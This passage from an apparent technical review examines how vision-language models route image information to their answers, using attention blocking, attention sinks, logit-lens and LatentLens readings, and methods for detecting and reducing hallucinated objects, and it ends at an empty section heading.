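Image information can reach an answer directly, when the position that produces the answer attends to image tokens. It can also go through the prompt, whose tokens come after the image and can take in information from it. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the direct route in every layer, InternVL2-76B still described the main objects but lost details such as a smartphone or a bagel. Compared with the objects in its original descriptions, the new ones had an F1 score of 0.4 (F1 penalises both missing and added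 objects). When they blocked only the prompt from attending to the image, F1 fell to zero, even though the answer tokens could still attend to every image token.

Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens hold a compressed description of the image that the model needs. The zero is weak evidence for this, though, because in the examples they print, the model apologised and wrote that it could not describe images. If the prompt's vectors contain no trace of a picture, the model may behave as if nobody had supplied one. Their more convincing result is that image attention in layers 20 to 40 alone, about a quarter of the network, was enough for an F1 of 0.75 to 0.81. That is close to the maximum, since noise in matching the objects of two descriptions limits F1 to about 0.8.

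For short answers, too, image information seems to reach the output through the text. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on six types of question about photographs, keeping only the questions it answered correctly. They blocked connections nine layers at a time and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the question from attending to the image lowered that probability by about 60% in the first few layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six types. Patches unrelated to the question accounted for most of the first drop, and patches showing the relevant objects accounted for most of the second. In the middle layers, the information moved from the question to the last position. Blocking the last position from attending directly to the image made almost no difference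 for most question types.

Other blocking experiments point to the direct route. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that accuracy fell somewhat when the final position could not attend to background patches in early layers. It also found little sign that the model gathers a summary of the picture in the last row of image tokens, as had been suggested.

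*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflict. The models it tested normally recognised objects through the direct route and judged spatial relations through the text. For locating objects, the route depended on the type of data. But when one route was blocked, the models could still solve the tasks through the other. The text route worked even with noise in place of the picture, once the researchers had copied in the text tokens' vectors from a run with a real picture. Blocking therefore shows which routes a model can do without, and these may well include routes it normally uses.

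The route from image to answer also depends on whether the model reasons in writing first. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects in drawn scenes and photographs. When the model gave only the number, blocking the answer tokens from attending to the image did not lower accuracy, as long as the question tokens could attend to it. The same blocking did lower accuracy when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

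Osaka and colleagues add a test that helps distinguish lost information from general disruption. They left all connections in place but replaced the stored image vectors with those from a copy of the scene in which some objects had a different colour, which changed the correct count. When they did this before the model had written down the colours it needed, its answers shifted towards the count in the other scene. Disruption alone would not push answers towards that particular number, so the model must have been using the content of the image tokens at that stage.

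### Weight without content

An image token can receive a high attention weight even though it has almost nothing to contribute. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to the same few image tokens whether it is processing "knife", "cup" or any other word. These tokens, called attention sinks, lie mostly in the background. Their vectors have extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533, as does the vector of the start-of-text marker, a well-known sink in language models.

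Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the image sinks, and performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a significant drop. They also measured the size of what a head actually copies from each token:

$$\lVert \alpha_{t,j} \, W h_j \rVert$$

The weighted length of the copied vector was much smaller for sinks than for other image tokens, despite their large attention weights. Suppose the strawberry token in the first example were a sink, with a copied vector $Wh_j$ of length 0.1, while the table token's vector had length 3. The sink would contribute 0.61 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06 and the table 0.08 × 3 = 0.24, so the sink would contribute a quarter as much despite having nearly eight times the weight. Even this corrected measure covers only what the head adds to the residual stream, which later layers may not use.

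One explanation for attention sinks is that a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its attention somewhere. Two results fit this. When Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the sinks' attention to other image tokens in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on three benchmarks. Moving it only in heads that already attended to image content improved the scores slightly. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that Gemma-4 has no strong image sinks in the layers that can attend to the usual sink in the text. In its other layers, a few image tokens receive 63 to 81% of the attention within the image.

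Sinks take too much attention to ignore when comparing models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* examined ten recent models at the layer where sinks are strongest. In seven of them, sinks took between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention on image tokens, and in the other three they took at most 12%. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks took 2% of image attention in the first and 24% in the second. If a head has a visual attention ratio of 0.6 and sinks take two thirds of that, 0.2 is left for the rest of the image.

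The language model seems to be the main source of these sinks. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that sink tokens have nearly identical vectors across images, even before the language model's first layer, so they can hardly describe the picture. Vision encoders also produce sinks, and *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) treats those that carry over into the language model as a separate group.

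Sinks also complicate the link between spread-out attention and invented objects. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Clearly Before Answering*, found that attention was more concentrated in hallucinated answers than in faithful ones. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, the ten most attended tokens held 36% of attention in hallucinated answers and 20% in faithful ones. This need not contradict the result on caption words, because if each head focuses on a different patch, the average over heads is still spread out. The two measurements also differ in task and method, since Chen, Zhu and colleagues weighted attention by its estimated influence on the answer.

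Removing the most attended image tokens raised the MME score until about ten were gone, and removing more lowered it. In one attention head, the ten most attended tokens were all background, and the patches showing a man's head ranked eleventh and twelfth, with about a tenth of the weight of each background sink.

### High attention at the moment of error

Sinks show that a token can receive high attention while passing on little content. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) raise a more direct objection to the common view, which predicts low attention to the image in the layers where a wrong answer takes over. They asked LLaVA-1.5 about a photograph of a cricketer: "Is the cricket bat under the batter's body?" The correct answer was "no", but the model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.58. When they passed the vector from each layer through the output layer,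 they found that "yes" had overtaken "no" well before the final layer. Attention to the image was high as this happened and peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

Cao and colleagues propose looking at the shape of attention instead of its total. They lay a head's weights out on the grid of image patches and compare each patch with its four neighbours:

$$(\Delta\alpha)_{x,y} = \alpha_{x+1,y} + \alpha_{x-1,y} + \alpha_{x,y+1} + \alpha_{x,y-1} - 4\alpha_{x,y}$$

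The Laplacian energy of a layer is the square root of the sum of the squares of these values, averaged over heads. It is low for smooth attention and high for jagged attention. For example, a weight of 0.1 on each of four patches gives an energy of 0.49 if the patches form a square block and 0.89 if they lie far apart.

In the cricket example, energy peaked around the layer where "yes" began to rise. It was lowest at a deeper layer, the only one after the rise began where "no" led again. Among the wrong answers on a hallucination subset of MME, the layer with the most attention to the image favoured the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 43% for the layer with the lowest energy.

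Those figures are good evidence that total attention doesn't indicate a correct answer, but weaker evidence that energy does. The questions are yes/no, so random guessing would recover about half of the correct answers. The sample also contains only cases where the final answer was wrong, and layers close to the output will usually agree with that answer. Some of the gap could therefore come from the depth of the two layers.

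The measure also doesn't separate the shape of the attention pattern from the total amount of attention. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that doubling all the weights doubles the energy. Putting the whole 0.4 on a single patch gives an energy of 1.79, twice that of the scattered pattern, whether the patch is a sink or a small object the question is about.

Energy works better as a practical tool. At each word, Cao and colleagues' method subtracts a small fraction of the highest-energy layer's scores from the final scores. For captions, it also adds some of the lowest-energy layer's scores. The method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 50.0% to 40.6%, without shortening the captions or losing real objects. It also raised the model's average accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 87.2%.

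Choosing the layers by total attention instead reduced the share of captions only to 48.0%. Using layer 20 every time, with no signal from attention, reduced it to 45.4%. So roughly half of the gain on captions does not depend on the shape of attention, though energy still beat every alternative in the comparison. The tests cover older models with up to about 9 billion parameters, and the method assumes that image tokens keep their positions on a grid.

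The cricket example is compatible with the averages from Jiang and colleagues. Models may pay less attention to the image on average when they invent objects, but still pay plenty of attention to it in many individual errors, as an AUROC of 0.74 implies. Some of those errors may be misreadings, as when a model takes a blue strawberry for a purple one.

An attention map narrows down where the information behind a single answer could have come from. If a head puts zero weight on a patch, it copied nothing directly from that patch in that layer, although the question's tokens may already carry the patch's content. If the weight on the bat is large, the head could have copied something about the bat. Testing whether the answer depended on that information requires an intervention, such as swapping in the vectors from another picture. Checking whether the network had the bat's position right requires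 examining what the original vectors contain.

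## What do image tokens hold when read as words?

The logit lens converts an intermediate vector into words by passing it through the model's output layer. Cao and colleagues applied it at the position where the model produces its answer, to find the layer at which "yes" overtook "no". Applied to the image tokens, it gives a rough description of what the network has encoded about each image patch.

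### From a vector to a list of words

Take an image token for a patch on a blue strawberry. Its running vector after layer $\ell$ is $h_i^{(\ell)}$. The model never needs a next word at this position, but researchers can treat the vector as if it were the final one at an answer position:

$$p_i^{(\ell)}(w) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U \, N(h_i^{(\ell)})\bigr)_w$$

$N$ is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The output matrix $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token and produces a score for each, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The reading is the list of tokens with the highest probabilities.

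Suppose vectors had two entries and the vocabulary had three words, with output rows (1, 2) for "blue", (2, 1) for "strawberry" and (1, 0) for "the". If the patch's vector is (6, 8), rescaling it to a root mean square of 1 gives (0.85, 1.13). The scores are then 3.11, 2.83 and 0.85, so "blue" comes first with a probability of 0.54. Without the rescaling, the scores would be 22, 20 and 6, and "blue" would have a probability of 0.88.

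Papers often omit $N$ from the formula, but it matters for any method that uses the probabilities. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that image tokens have much longer vectors than text tokens, often 10 to 100 times as long.

Image tokens normally come before the question and cannot attend to it, so the words read from them depend only on the picture, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. An image patch showing a strawberry gives the same words whether the question asks about colour or number. In one of that paper's examples, tokens inside the outline of a plate give no useful words in the early layers, but give "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

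Reading image tokens as words can work even though developers train these models to predict text and never train an image token to predict anything. A likely reason is that each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so vectors in different layers tend to share a coordinate system. The layers that move text vectors towards particular words also process the image tokens, and may move them in similar directions.

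This isn't guaranteed, however, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then return nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable even on some text-only models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and warns that the same feature may take a different form in different layers. So a readable word is some evidence of what a vector contains, but a vector that yields no readable word may contain just as much information.

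### Is the object at its own patches?

The vision encoder passes information between patches, so a strawberry's colour could in principle end up anywhere in the image tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, by Neo, Ong and colleagues, tests where it goes. They selected 4,318 photographs with a single small target object that the model named correctly in the original but missed when noise covered it. They then replaced some of the image tokens with an average vector computed from 50,000 other images, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

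| Tokens replaced | Average number | Object missing from description | Wrong yes/no answer | Wrong answer to questions such as "What is on the bed?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's own patches | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Own patches and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Top tokens by integrated gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

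Most of the information about an object seems to stay in the tokens at or next to its position in the image. The adjacent patches matter a good deal, presumably because the encoder spreads information to them. Removing the tokens with unusually large vectors, which might have held a summary of the whole image, had little effect.

LLaVA-1.5's percentages for descriptions and yes/no answers seem to come from about 40 images rather than 4,318, because each equals a whole number divided by 39 or 41. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, shows the same pattern of results, apparently on several hundred images. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on three models and likewise found that naming an object depends on the tokens that cover it. Locating the object depends on them even more.

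The filter also removed every image where the model could guess the object from its surroundings, so the result applies to objects that the model identifies by sight. Lan and colleagues had found that guesses from surroundings are common.

Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects. In the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% of the object's patches had the object's name as their top word. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. Picking the best layer afterwards inflates these figures, but counting only the category name as a match lowers them. For example, patches of a patterned sweater gave "diam" (the start of "diamond") and "cross", which describe the picture better than "sweater" would.

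The word read from an image token can also be irrelevant to the model's answer. In a photograph of several apples, some background tokens read as numbers that might have been a count. Replacing those tokens with the average vector did not change the model's description. The numbers still appeared in the readings, so something other than the content of those patches must have produced them.

### Scoring objects and editing them out

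If real objects leave readable traces in the image tokens and invented ones do not, the lens can serve as a detector. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, define the internal confidence of an object $o$ as its highest probability at any image token in any layer:

$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\, i} \; p_i^{(\ell)}(o)$$

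With 576 image tokens and 32 layers, the internal confidence $c_o$ is the largest of 18,432 probabilities. The researchers collected captions of 5,000 photographs and used $c_o$ to separate real objects from invented ones. The AUROC was 0.83 for InstructBLIP and 0.68 for LLaVA-1.5. The output probability, which is the probability the model gave the word when writing it, was close to chance, at 0.55 and 0.47. In a smaller test, the AUROC of internal confidence was 0.75 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.83 for Cambrian-1, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 for the output probability.

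Because the score takes the maximum over so many readings, a single stray reading anywhere in the picture can make an invented object pass as real. General words cause the opposite error, making a real object look invented. How well the score works varies greatly between categories, and Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues suspect that it does badly on "person" because patches showing people give more specific words such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl".

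The readings are more impressive for locating objects. The researchers computed the confidence separately for each patch and marked the patches above a threshold as the object. This assigned 76% of pixels correctly to object or background, compared with 67% for a map made from LLaVA's attention weights. The words therefore tend to appear where the object is, and they follow its outline better than attention does.

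Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues also tried to remove objects from captions by editing the image tokens. They ran the object's name through the language model to get a text vector $t$, then subtracted that direction from every image token that pointed partly along it:

$$h_i' = h_i - \alpha \, \frac{h_i \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2} \, t \qquad \text{if } h_i \cdot t > 0$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along the direction exactly. The value used for LLaVA-1.5, $\alpha = 3.5$, reverses the component's sign, so 0.4 becomes 0.4 − 3.5 × 0.4 = −1.0. The edit therefore pushes the image tokens away from the object's name rather than only erasing it.

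When they edited out one object at a time, invented objects disappeared from LLaVA's captions in 86% of cases and real ones in 7%. The researchers conclude that invented objects are represented more weakly in the image tokens. This fits the model's lower internal confidence in those objects, but a word the model was only slightly likely to write might also disappear after any edit of similar size. Making an edit of that size in a random direction would distinguish the two explanations.

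Removing an invented object also tends to introduce another. When the researchers tried to remove all the invented objects they knew of from LLaVA's captions, about 73% of those objects disappeared. But the total number of invented objects fell by only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348, so the edited captions must have contained roughly 2,000 new ones. The number of correctly named objects hardly changed. Using internal confidence to choose what to remove, without knowing the right answers, gave a similar reduction of 24% on another set of photographs.

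### Equal attention, different words

Internal confidence does not account for which patches the model attended to when it wrote the word. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines internal confidence with this attention evidence.

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 COCO photographs. When the model wrote the name of an object, its attention to the image was high in the first two layers, low in layers 3 to 19, dominant in layers 20 to 27, and lower again after. The paper found no systematic difference in image attention between real and invented objects in layers 20 to 27. Its supplement reports the same for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

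This seems to contradict Jiang, Chen and colleagues, who found less attention to the image for invented objects. They found that gap in earlier layers, 5 to 18, which is part of the explanation. But the supplement describes the curves for real and invented objects as highly similar across all layers, so the choice of layers is probably not the whole explanation. Jiang, Chen and colleagues also asked for detailed descriptions, where many invented objects appear late, and this may account for some of their gap.

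The words decoded from the attended patches did differ. When LLaVA correctly wrote "suitcase", the most attended patches lay on the suitcase and decoded to "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended just as strongly to a blurry patch on the ground, but that patch did not decode to "phone" or anything similar.

Wang, Yang and colleagues covered the attended patches in the picture and had the model write a new caption, to test whether those patches had caused the error. About two thirds of the invented objects disappeared. The researchers call these cases visual uncertainty, meaning that the model mistook something ambiguous for an object. An invented handbag came from clothing folds that the lens decoded as "bottle", and an invented bicycle came from a blurry background that it decoded as "truck" or "motor".

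The remaining third persisted after the masking, and attention moved to other patches. The researchers attribute these cases to a contextual prior, an expectation based on the rest of the scene. For an invented microwave in a kitchen, the attended patches read as "vent", and for an invented chair in a bedroom, they read as "lamp". Both words were correct for the patches, so the model had apparently encoded what was there but still named something else.

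The ratio of 2 to 1 is less certain than the existence of the two groups. An object that the model was only slightly inclined to mention may disappear whichever part of the picture the researchers cover, so the ratio needs a control that masks other parts. The opposite mistake is possible if the researchers covered only three patches, the number their detector examines. A misread towel that spans twenty patches would then survive the masking and be counted as a contextual prior.

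*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) gives independent evidence for the larger group. Removing about 1.5% of the image tokens, which would be eight or nine of LLaVA's 576, suppressed much of the object hallucination in several models. That would be surprising if nearly all invented objects came from the model's expectations about the scene.

Wang, Yang and colleagues used the mismatch to build a detector called the Logit-Lens Consistency Check. For each noun with enough attention on the image in layers 20 to 27, it takes the three most attended image tokens and reads the top word at each. It flags the object as invented unless the words match its name, counting fragments and near-synonyms as matches.

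They compared the check with three other detectors on LLaVA-1.5-7B captions of 500 photographs (recall is the share of invented objects that a detector flags):

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Attention in layers 5–18 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Internal confidence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Uncertainty of the output | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

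The ranking is more informative than the scores, because F1 depends on how common invented objects are. A detector that flagged every object would have an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of them were invented and 0.67 if half were. Both detectors use the same lens, so the advantage over internal confidence suggests that knowing which patches to read helps.

This check misses some errors. If a model misreads a blue strawberry as purple, the attended patches may well give "purple" too, and the answer will pass. The check can also flag a real object as hallucinated when the three most attended tokens are attention sinks, which carry almost no content.

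Each type of error has its own remedy. For visual uncertainty, the method keeps the caption written with the suspicious patches covered. If the object is still there, the method adds the lens reading to the model's own scores:

$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl((1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{patch}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{masked}}\bigr)$$

Here $z_{\text{patch}}$ contains the lens scores at the most attended image token, and $z_{\text{masked}}$ contains the model's next-word scores with the patches covered. In the kitchen example, this raises "vent" and similar words relative to "microwave".

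Together, the two remedies cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object from 49.8% to 26.8%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's share from 31.4% to 24.0%. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the LLaVA captions covered as many real objects as before. But two methods that mainly raise attention to the image also cut LLaVA's share, to 32.1% and 29.8%, which suggests that the amount of attention does affect hallucination.

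### Content or the next word?

The output matrix converts a vector into a prediction of the next word, which may not describe what is at the current position. For example, Krojer and colleagues applied the logit lens to an image token on the written word "couch" in a picture and got "potato", which completes the phrase "couch potato".

Their alternative, LatentLens, compares image tokens with words in context. They ran about three million short descriptions of picture regions through the language model and stored the vectors of individual words at several layers. For each image token, they found the five stored vectors closest to it in direction. For the same token on "couch", this gave "couch".

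GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the top five words related to the patch, and agreed with the researchers' own annotations in 84% of cases. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers they examined, 68% of image tokens were readable with LatentLens, 32% with a method that compares image tokens with the model's input vectors for words, and 24% with the logit lens.

The logit lens and LatentLens differ most in the early layers. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues built by training a projector between a fixed encoder and a fixed language model, the logit lens made less than a quarter of the image tokens readable in the lower layers. In later layers, the share depended on the language model. It was 60 to 80% for models based on OLMo but low for some based on Llama 3. With LatentLens, the share mostly stayed between 60 and 85% from the first layer to the last.

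They also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the output matrix. It did not help:

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SigLIP | 7% | 9% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B, DINOv2 | 7% | 6% | 77% |
| Qwen2 7B, SigLIP | 11% | 7% | 74% |
| OLMo 7B, CLIP | 34% | 25% | 72% |

This makes sense if next-word prediction is the problem, because the tuned lens learns to match the model's final prediction more closely.

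The word "plate" appears only in the middle layers of the logit lens, but much of the patch's content is probably there from the start, in a form that the output matrix cannot read. The network may therefore not be working out gradually what the patch shows. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering the language model already resemble text vectors from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. These image tokens then change little until the middle of the network, while text tokens change greatly within the first few layers.

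The 68% should also be compared with a baseline. Every description in the collection is about a picture, so even a poor match may give a plausible visual word, and the judge accepted words that were only loosely related to the patch or that described something elsewhere in the image. With a barely trained projector, about 12% of tokens counted as readable. With a model trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, about 38% did, because of general words such as "background" and "outside". LatentLens is still well above both figures, but not every readable token has a specific description. On off-the-shelf models, the average share of readable tokens ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for two models with over 30 billion parameters.

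For a detector, a missing word is therefore poor evidence that the object is missing. Internal confidence searches all the layers, including early ones where the logit lens recovers little. The consistency check avoids those layers, but it would raise many false alarms on a model whose late layers are also unreadable. Its published detection scores are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so they are weak evidence about how it would perform on models based on Llama 3. A next-word reading could also hide an invented object. If a patch of kitchen worktop gave "microwave" because the word often follows in descriptions of kitchens, the lens would be repeating the language prior the detector is supposed to catch. Replacing the logit lens with LatentLens might help, but Krojer and colleagues have not tested whether their readings affect what a model writes.

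### Commas and articles in the late layers

Even in late layers, image tokens can decode to words with no visual content. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, applied the logit lens in layers 26 to 28 and found patches that decoded to commas, "a", "in" and "by". They attribute this to a few directions that image tokens share with text of all kinds.

To find these directions, they collected the vectors of words in captions and computed their principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then subtracted each image token's component along the top few:

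$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl((v - m) \cdot u_i\bigr)\, u_i$$

Here $m$ is the average text vector and $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are the top components. After the subtraction, one patch's word changed from "a" to "doorway", and another's from "by" to "refrigerator". The paper shows only eleven such patches from four pictures, too few to estimate how often the correction works.

Saini and colleagues argue that the shared directions overshadow visual detail and cause hallucination. As evidence, they trained a linear probe to tell which of 80 kinds of object a picture contained, and it did better at every layer after they subtracted those directions. Subtracting a direction cannot add information, so the visual detail must already have been in the vectors. The result shows that subtraction made the detail easier for a linear probe to extract, but the rest of the network may have had no trouble extracting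 it before.

The LatentLens findings suggest a simpler explanation for the commas. Late layers prepare the next word, and the most common next words are articles, prepositions and punctuation. In that case, the lens would give "a" for an image token showing a bench whether or not the bench influenced the answer.

The subtraction reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, although LLaVA also named slightly fewer of the real objects. So the shared directions seem to play some part in hallucination, even if the punctuation comes mostly from the lens.

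This problem most affects detectors that use the top word at a patch, because a comma at a real bench looks like a mismatch. It also lowers internal confidence, since any probability assigned to "a" is unavailable to "bench". *Encoded but Unused* uses a word's rank in the vocabulary, which falls only a few places when a few common words rank above it. Another option would be to compare the score of "bench" at a patch with its average score over many other pictures, which would largely cancel what all image tokens share.

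## Does the model fail to see, or fail to use what it saw?

Suppose a model answers "red" to the question about the blue strawberry. It may have failed to see the blue, because the picture was too coarse or the encoder lost the colour, so the language model never received it in a usable form. Or it may have failed to use what it saw, so that "red" scored higher even though the image tokens contained the blue. More pixels or a better encoder might fix the first failure, but the second calls for changes to the language model.

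The two explanations predict different results inside the network. One way to test them is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from internal vectors. If the model failed to see the colour, the probe should find it less often when the answer is wrong than when it is right. If the model saw the colour but failed to use it, the probe should do equally well in both cases. A second test is activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another. Researchers could take a run that ended in "red" and replace its image tokens with those from a larger, clearer picture of the same strawberry. This should correct the answer if the model failed to see the colour, but help much less if it failed to use it.

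### Blue bananas in ten models

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, make a detailed case that models see what is in the image but fail to use it. They tested ten open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on Visual-Counterfact. Their version has 493 recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and 727 examples that reverse the usual sizes of two objects. They applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer and compared the scores of the picture's answer ("blue") and the usual answer ("yellow").

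On the colour pictures, the picture's answer took a stable lead at an average depth of 36% of the network in DeepSeek-Janus and 71% in Qwen2-VL, with the other models in between. An early lead did not make a model reliable. LLaVA-OneVision reached this point at 60% depth and InternVL2 at 66%, but at the final layer the picture's answer was ahead on 96% of pictures in LLaVA-OneVision and only 58% in InternVL2. Larger versions of the weaker models did better, with InternVL2 rising to 87% at 26 billion parameters. The results on object size are less trustworthy, because the models responded erratically when asked which object was smaller instead of bigger.

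The researchers then compared successes with failures. For each object, they measured the distance between the model's vectors for the recoloured and ordinary pictures shortly before the crossover. In all ten models, the average distance for successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times that for failures. They also trained probes on seven smaller models. A tenth of the way into the network, the probes' AUROC was above 0.86 in every model, and by the middle it was about 0.99. Early in the network, the probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures.

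Across those seven models, the success rate rose with the final gap between the two answers' scores (rank correlation ρ = 0.847) but showed no clear link to the distance between vectors (ρ = 0.198). Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour well but err when choosing between the two answers.

The first correlation is nearly true by definition. The success rate is the share of pictures on which "blue" outscores "yellow" at the final layer, so a model with a larger average gap will usually have a higher success rate. The second correlation compares distances across models whose vectors have very different scales, with averages from 3.8 to 179. Seven models are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The comparison of successes and failures within each model is better evidence.

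Even there, some of the failures may not have been wrong answers. InternVL2's accuracy was 58% in the logit lens analysis but 83.6% in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, so the two analyses probably used different scoring.

### A readable colour need not be a usable one

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. Their probes were not trained on such labels, so they may have learned to tell recoloured pictures from ordinary ones rather than blue from green. Traces of the editing could be enough to distinguish the recoloured pictures.

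Even if a probe could predict an object's true colour from the model's activations, this would not show that the model uses that information. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) explains that a probe may exploit a feature that merely correlates with the property, so researchers need control tasks and causal tests to find out what the network uses.

The patching experiments are causal, but they test cases where the model correctly answered with the picture's colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied vectors from the run with a yellow banana into the run with a blue one, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis. Replacing the vectors at every position changed 60 to 84% of answers from the picture's colour to the usual one, while replacing only the vector at the last position changed 0 to 1%.

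We can learn little about that layer from the large effect, because replacing the vectors at every position would have the same effect at any layer. The later layers would receive only vectors from the yellow-banana run, so the model would give the same next word as it does for a yellow banana. Partial replacements are more informative. Replacing only the vectors at the image tokens changed 51 to 84% of answers, while replacing only those at the text tokens changed at most 2%, so at this depth the colour that mattered was still mostly in the image tokens. This shows that the models used the colour when they answered "blue", but not that a usable colour was there when they answered "yellow".

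Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's vectors as it runs, does test the failures. The researchers derived the directions from differences between recoloured and ordinary pictures. InternVL2 gained the most, 3.8 points, with steering correcting 14 of its roughly 48 wrong answers and making 3 right ones wrong. Steering worked best at layer 3 of 32 and hardly at all near the crossover. Steering that early might help the model use a colour it had encoded clearly, but it might equally strengthen one it had encoded faintly.

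Steering can also improve answers without using the picture. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B could read vertical direction with 94% accuracy, while the model's answers were not far above chance. Pushing the vectors along the decoded direction improved the answers by 20.5 points. The same push with a blank grey picture improved them by 19.1 points, so nearly all the gain came from strengthening an expectation. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report no blank-picture control.

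A probe can also fail to find information that the model uses. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five concepts on which a model scored at least 93% while the best of three probes reached at most 67%. Three of the concepts concerned parts of a person, such as hair or skin. The probes averaged all the image tokens for the person, which probably diluted the signal from the few relevant ones.

### Errors on ordinary photographs

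Recoloured bananas are also an easy test of perception, because the changed colour covers a whole object. *Encoded but Unused* examines how often errors on ordinary photographs are failures to use what the model saw, using questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 crowded scenes. For each error, a probe checked whether the image tokens contained evidence of both the object and its correct attribute. They did in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

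Since the probe can be wrong, the paper also derives a lower bound for the true share $\mu$ of errors with usable evidence:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after noise on the object})}$$

The noisy pictures stand in for cases where the evidence is missing. The probe found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that it found nothing in about 69% of them after the researchers added noise. If the probe finds nothing at least that often when the evidence is absent, then at most 0.156/0.69, or about 22.5%, of the errors lack the evidence, and at least 77.5% have it. The corresponding lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

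That assumption could fail if the probe guesses the colour from the object. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that linear probes can read an object's usual colour from greyscale pictures. Expectations about colour can therefore enter through the image tokens as well as the language model. In an ordinary photograph the usual colour is often the correct one, so a probe could read "yellow" from a picture of a banana even if the encoder had lost the banana's colour. Noise hides the banana's shape as well as its colour, so the bound would not correct for this.

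A further experiment gives the estimate some support. When the researchers increased attention to the relevant object at every layer, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The errors with evidence were easier to fix, though about three quarters of them remained.

Invented objects in captions provide weaker evidence. Cho and Kim examined 190 points where Qwen2.5-VL-7B named an absent object. At least one object that was actually in the image appeared among the 50 next most likely words in 63.2% of cases, and among the next 500 in 95.8%. But many real objects are easy to guess from the scene or the caption so far, so they might rank high even without the picture.

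### When the picture reaches the answer position

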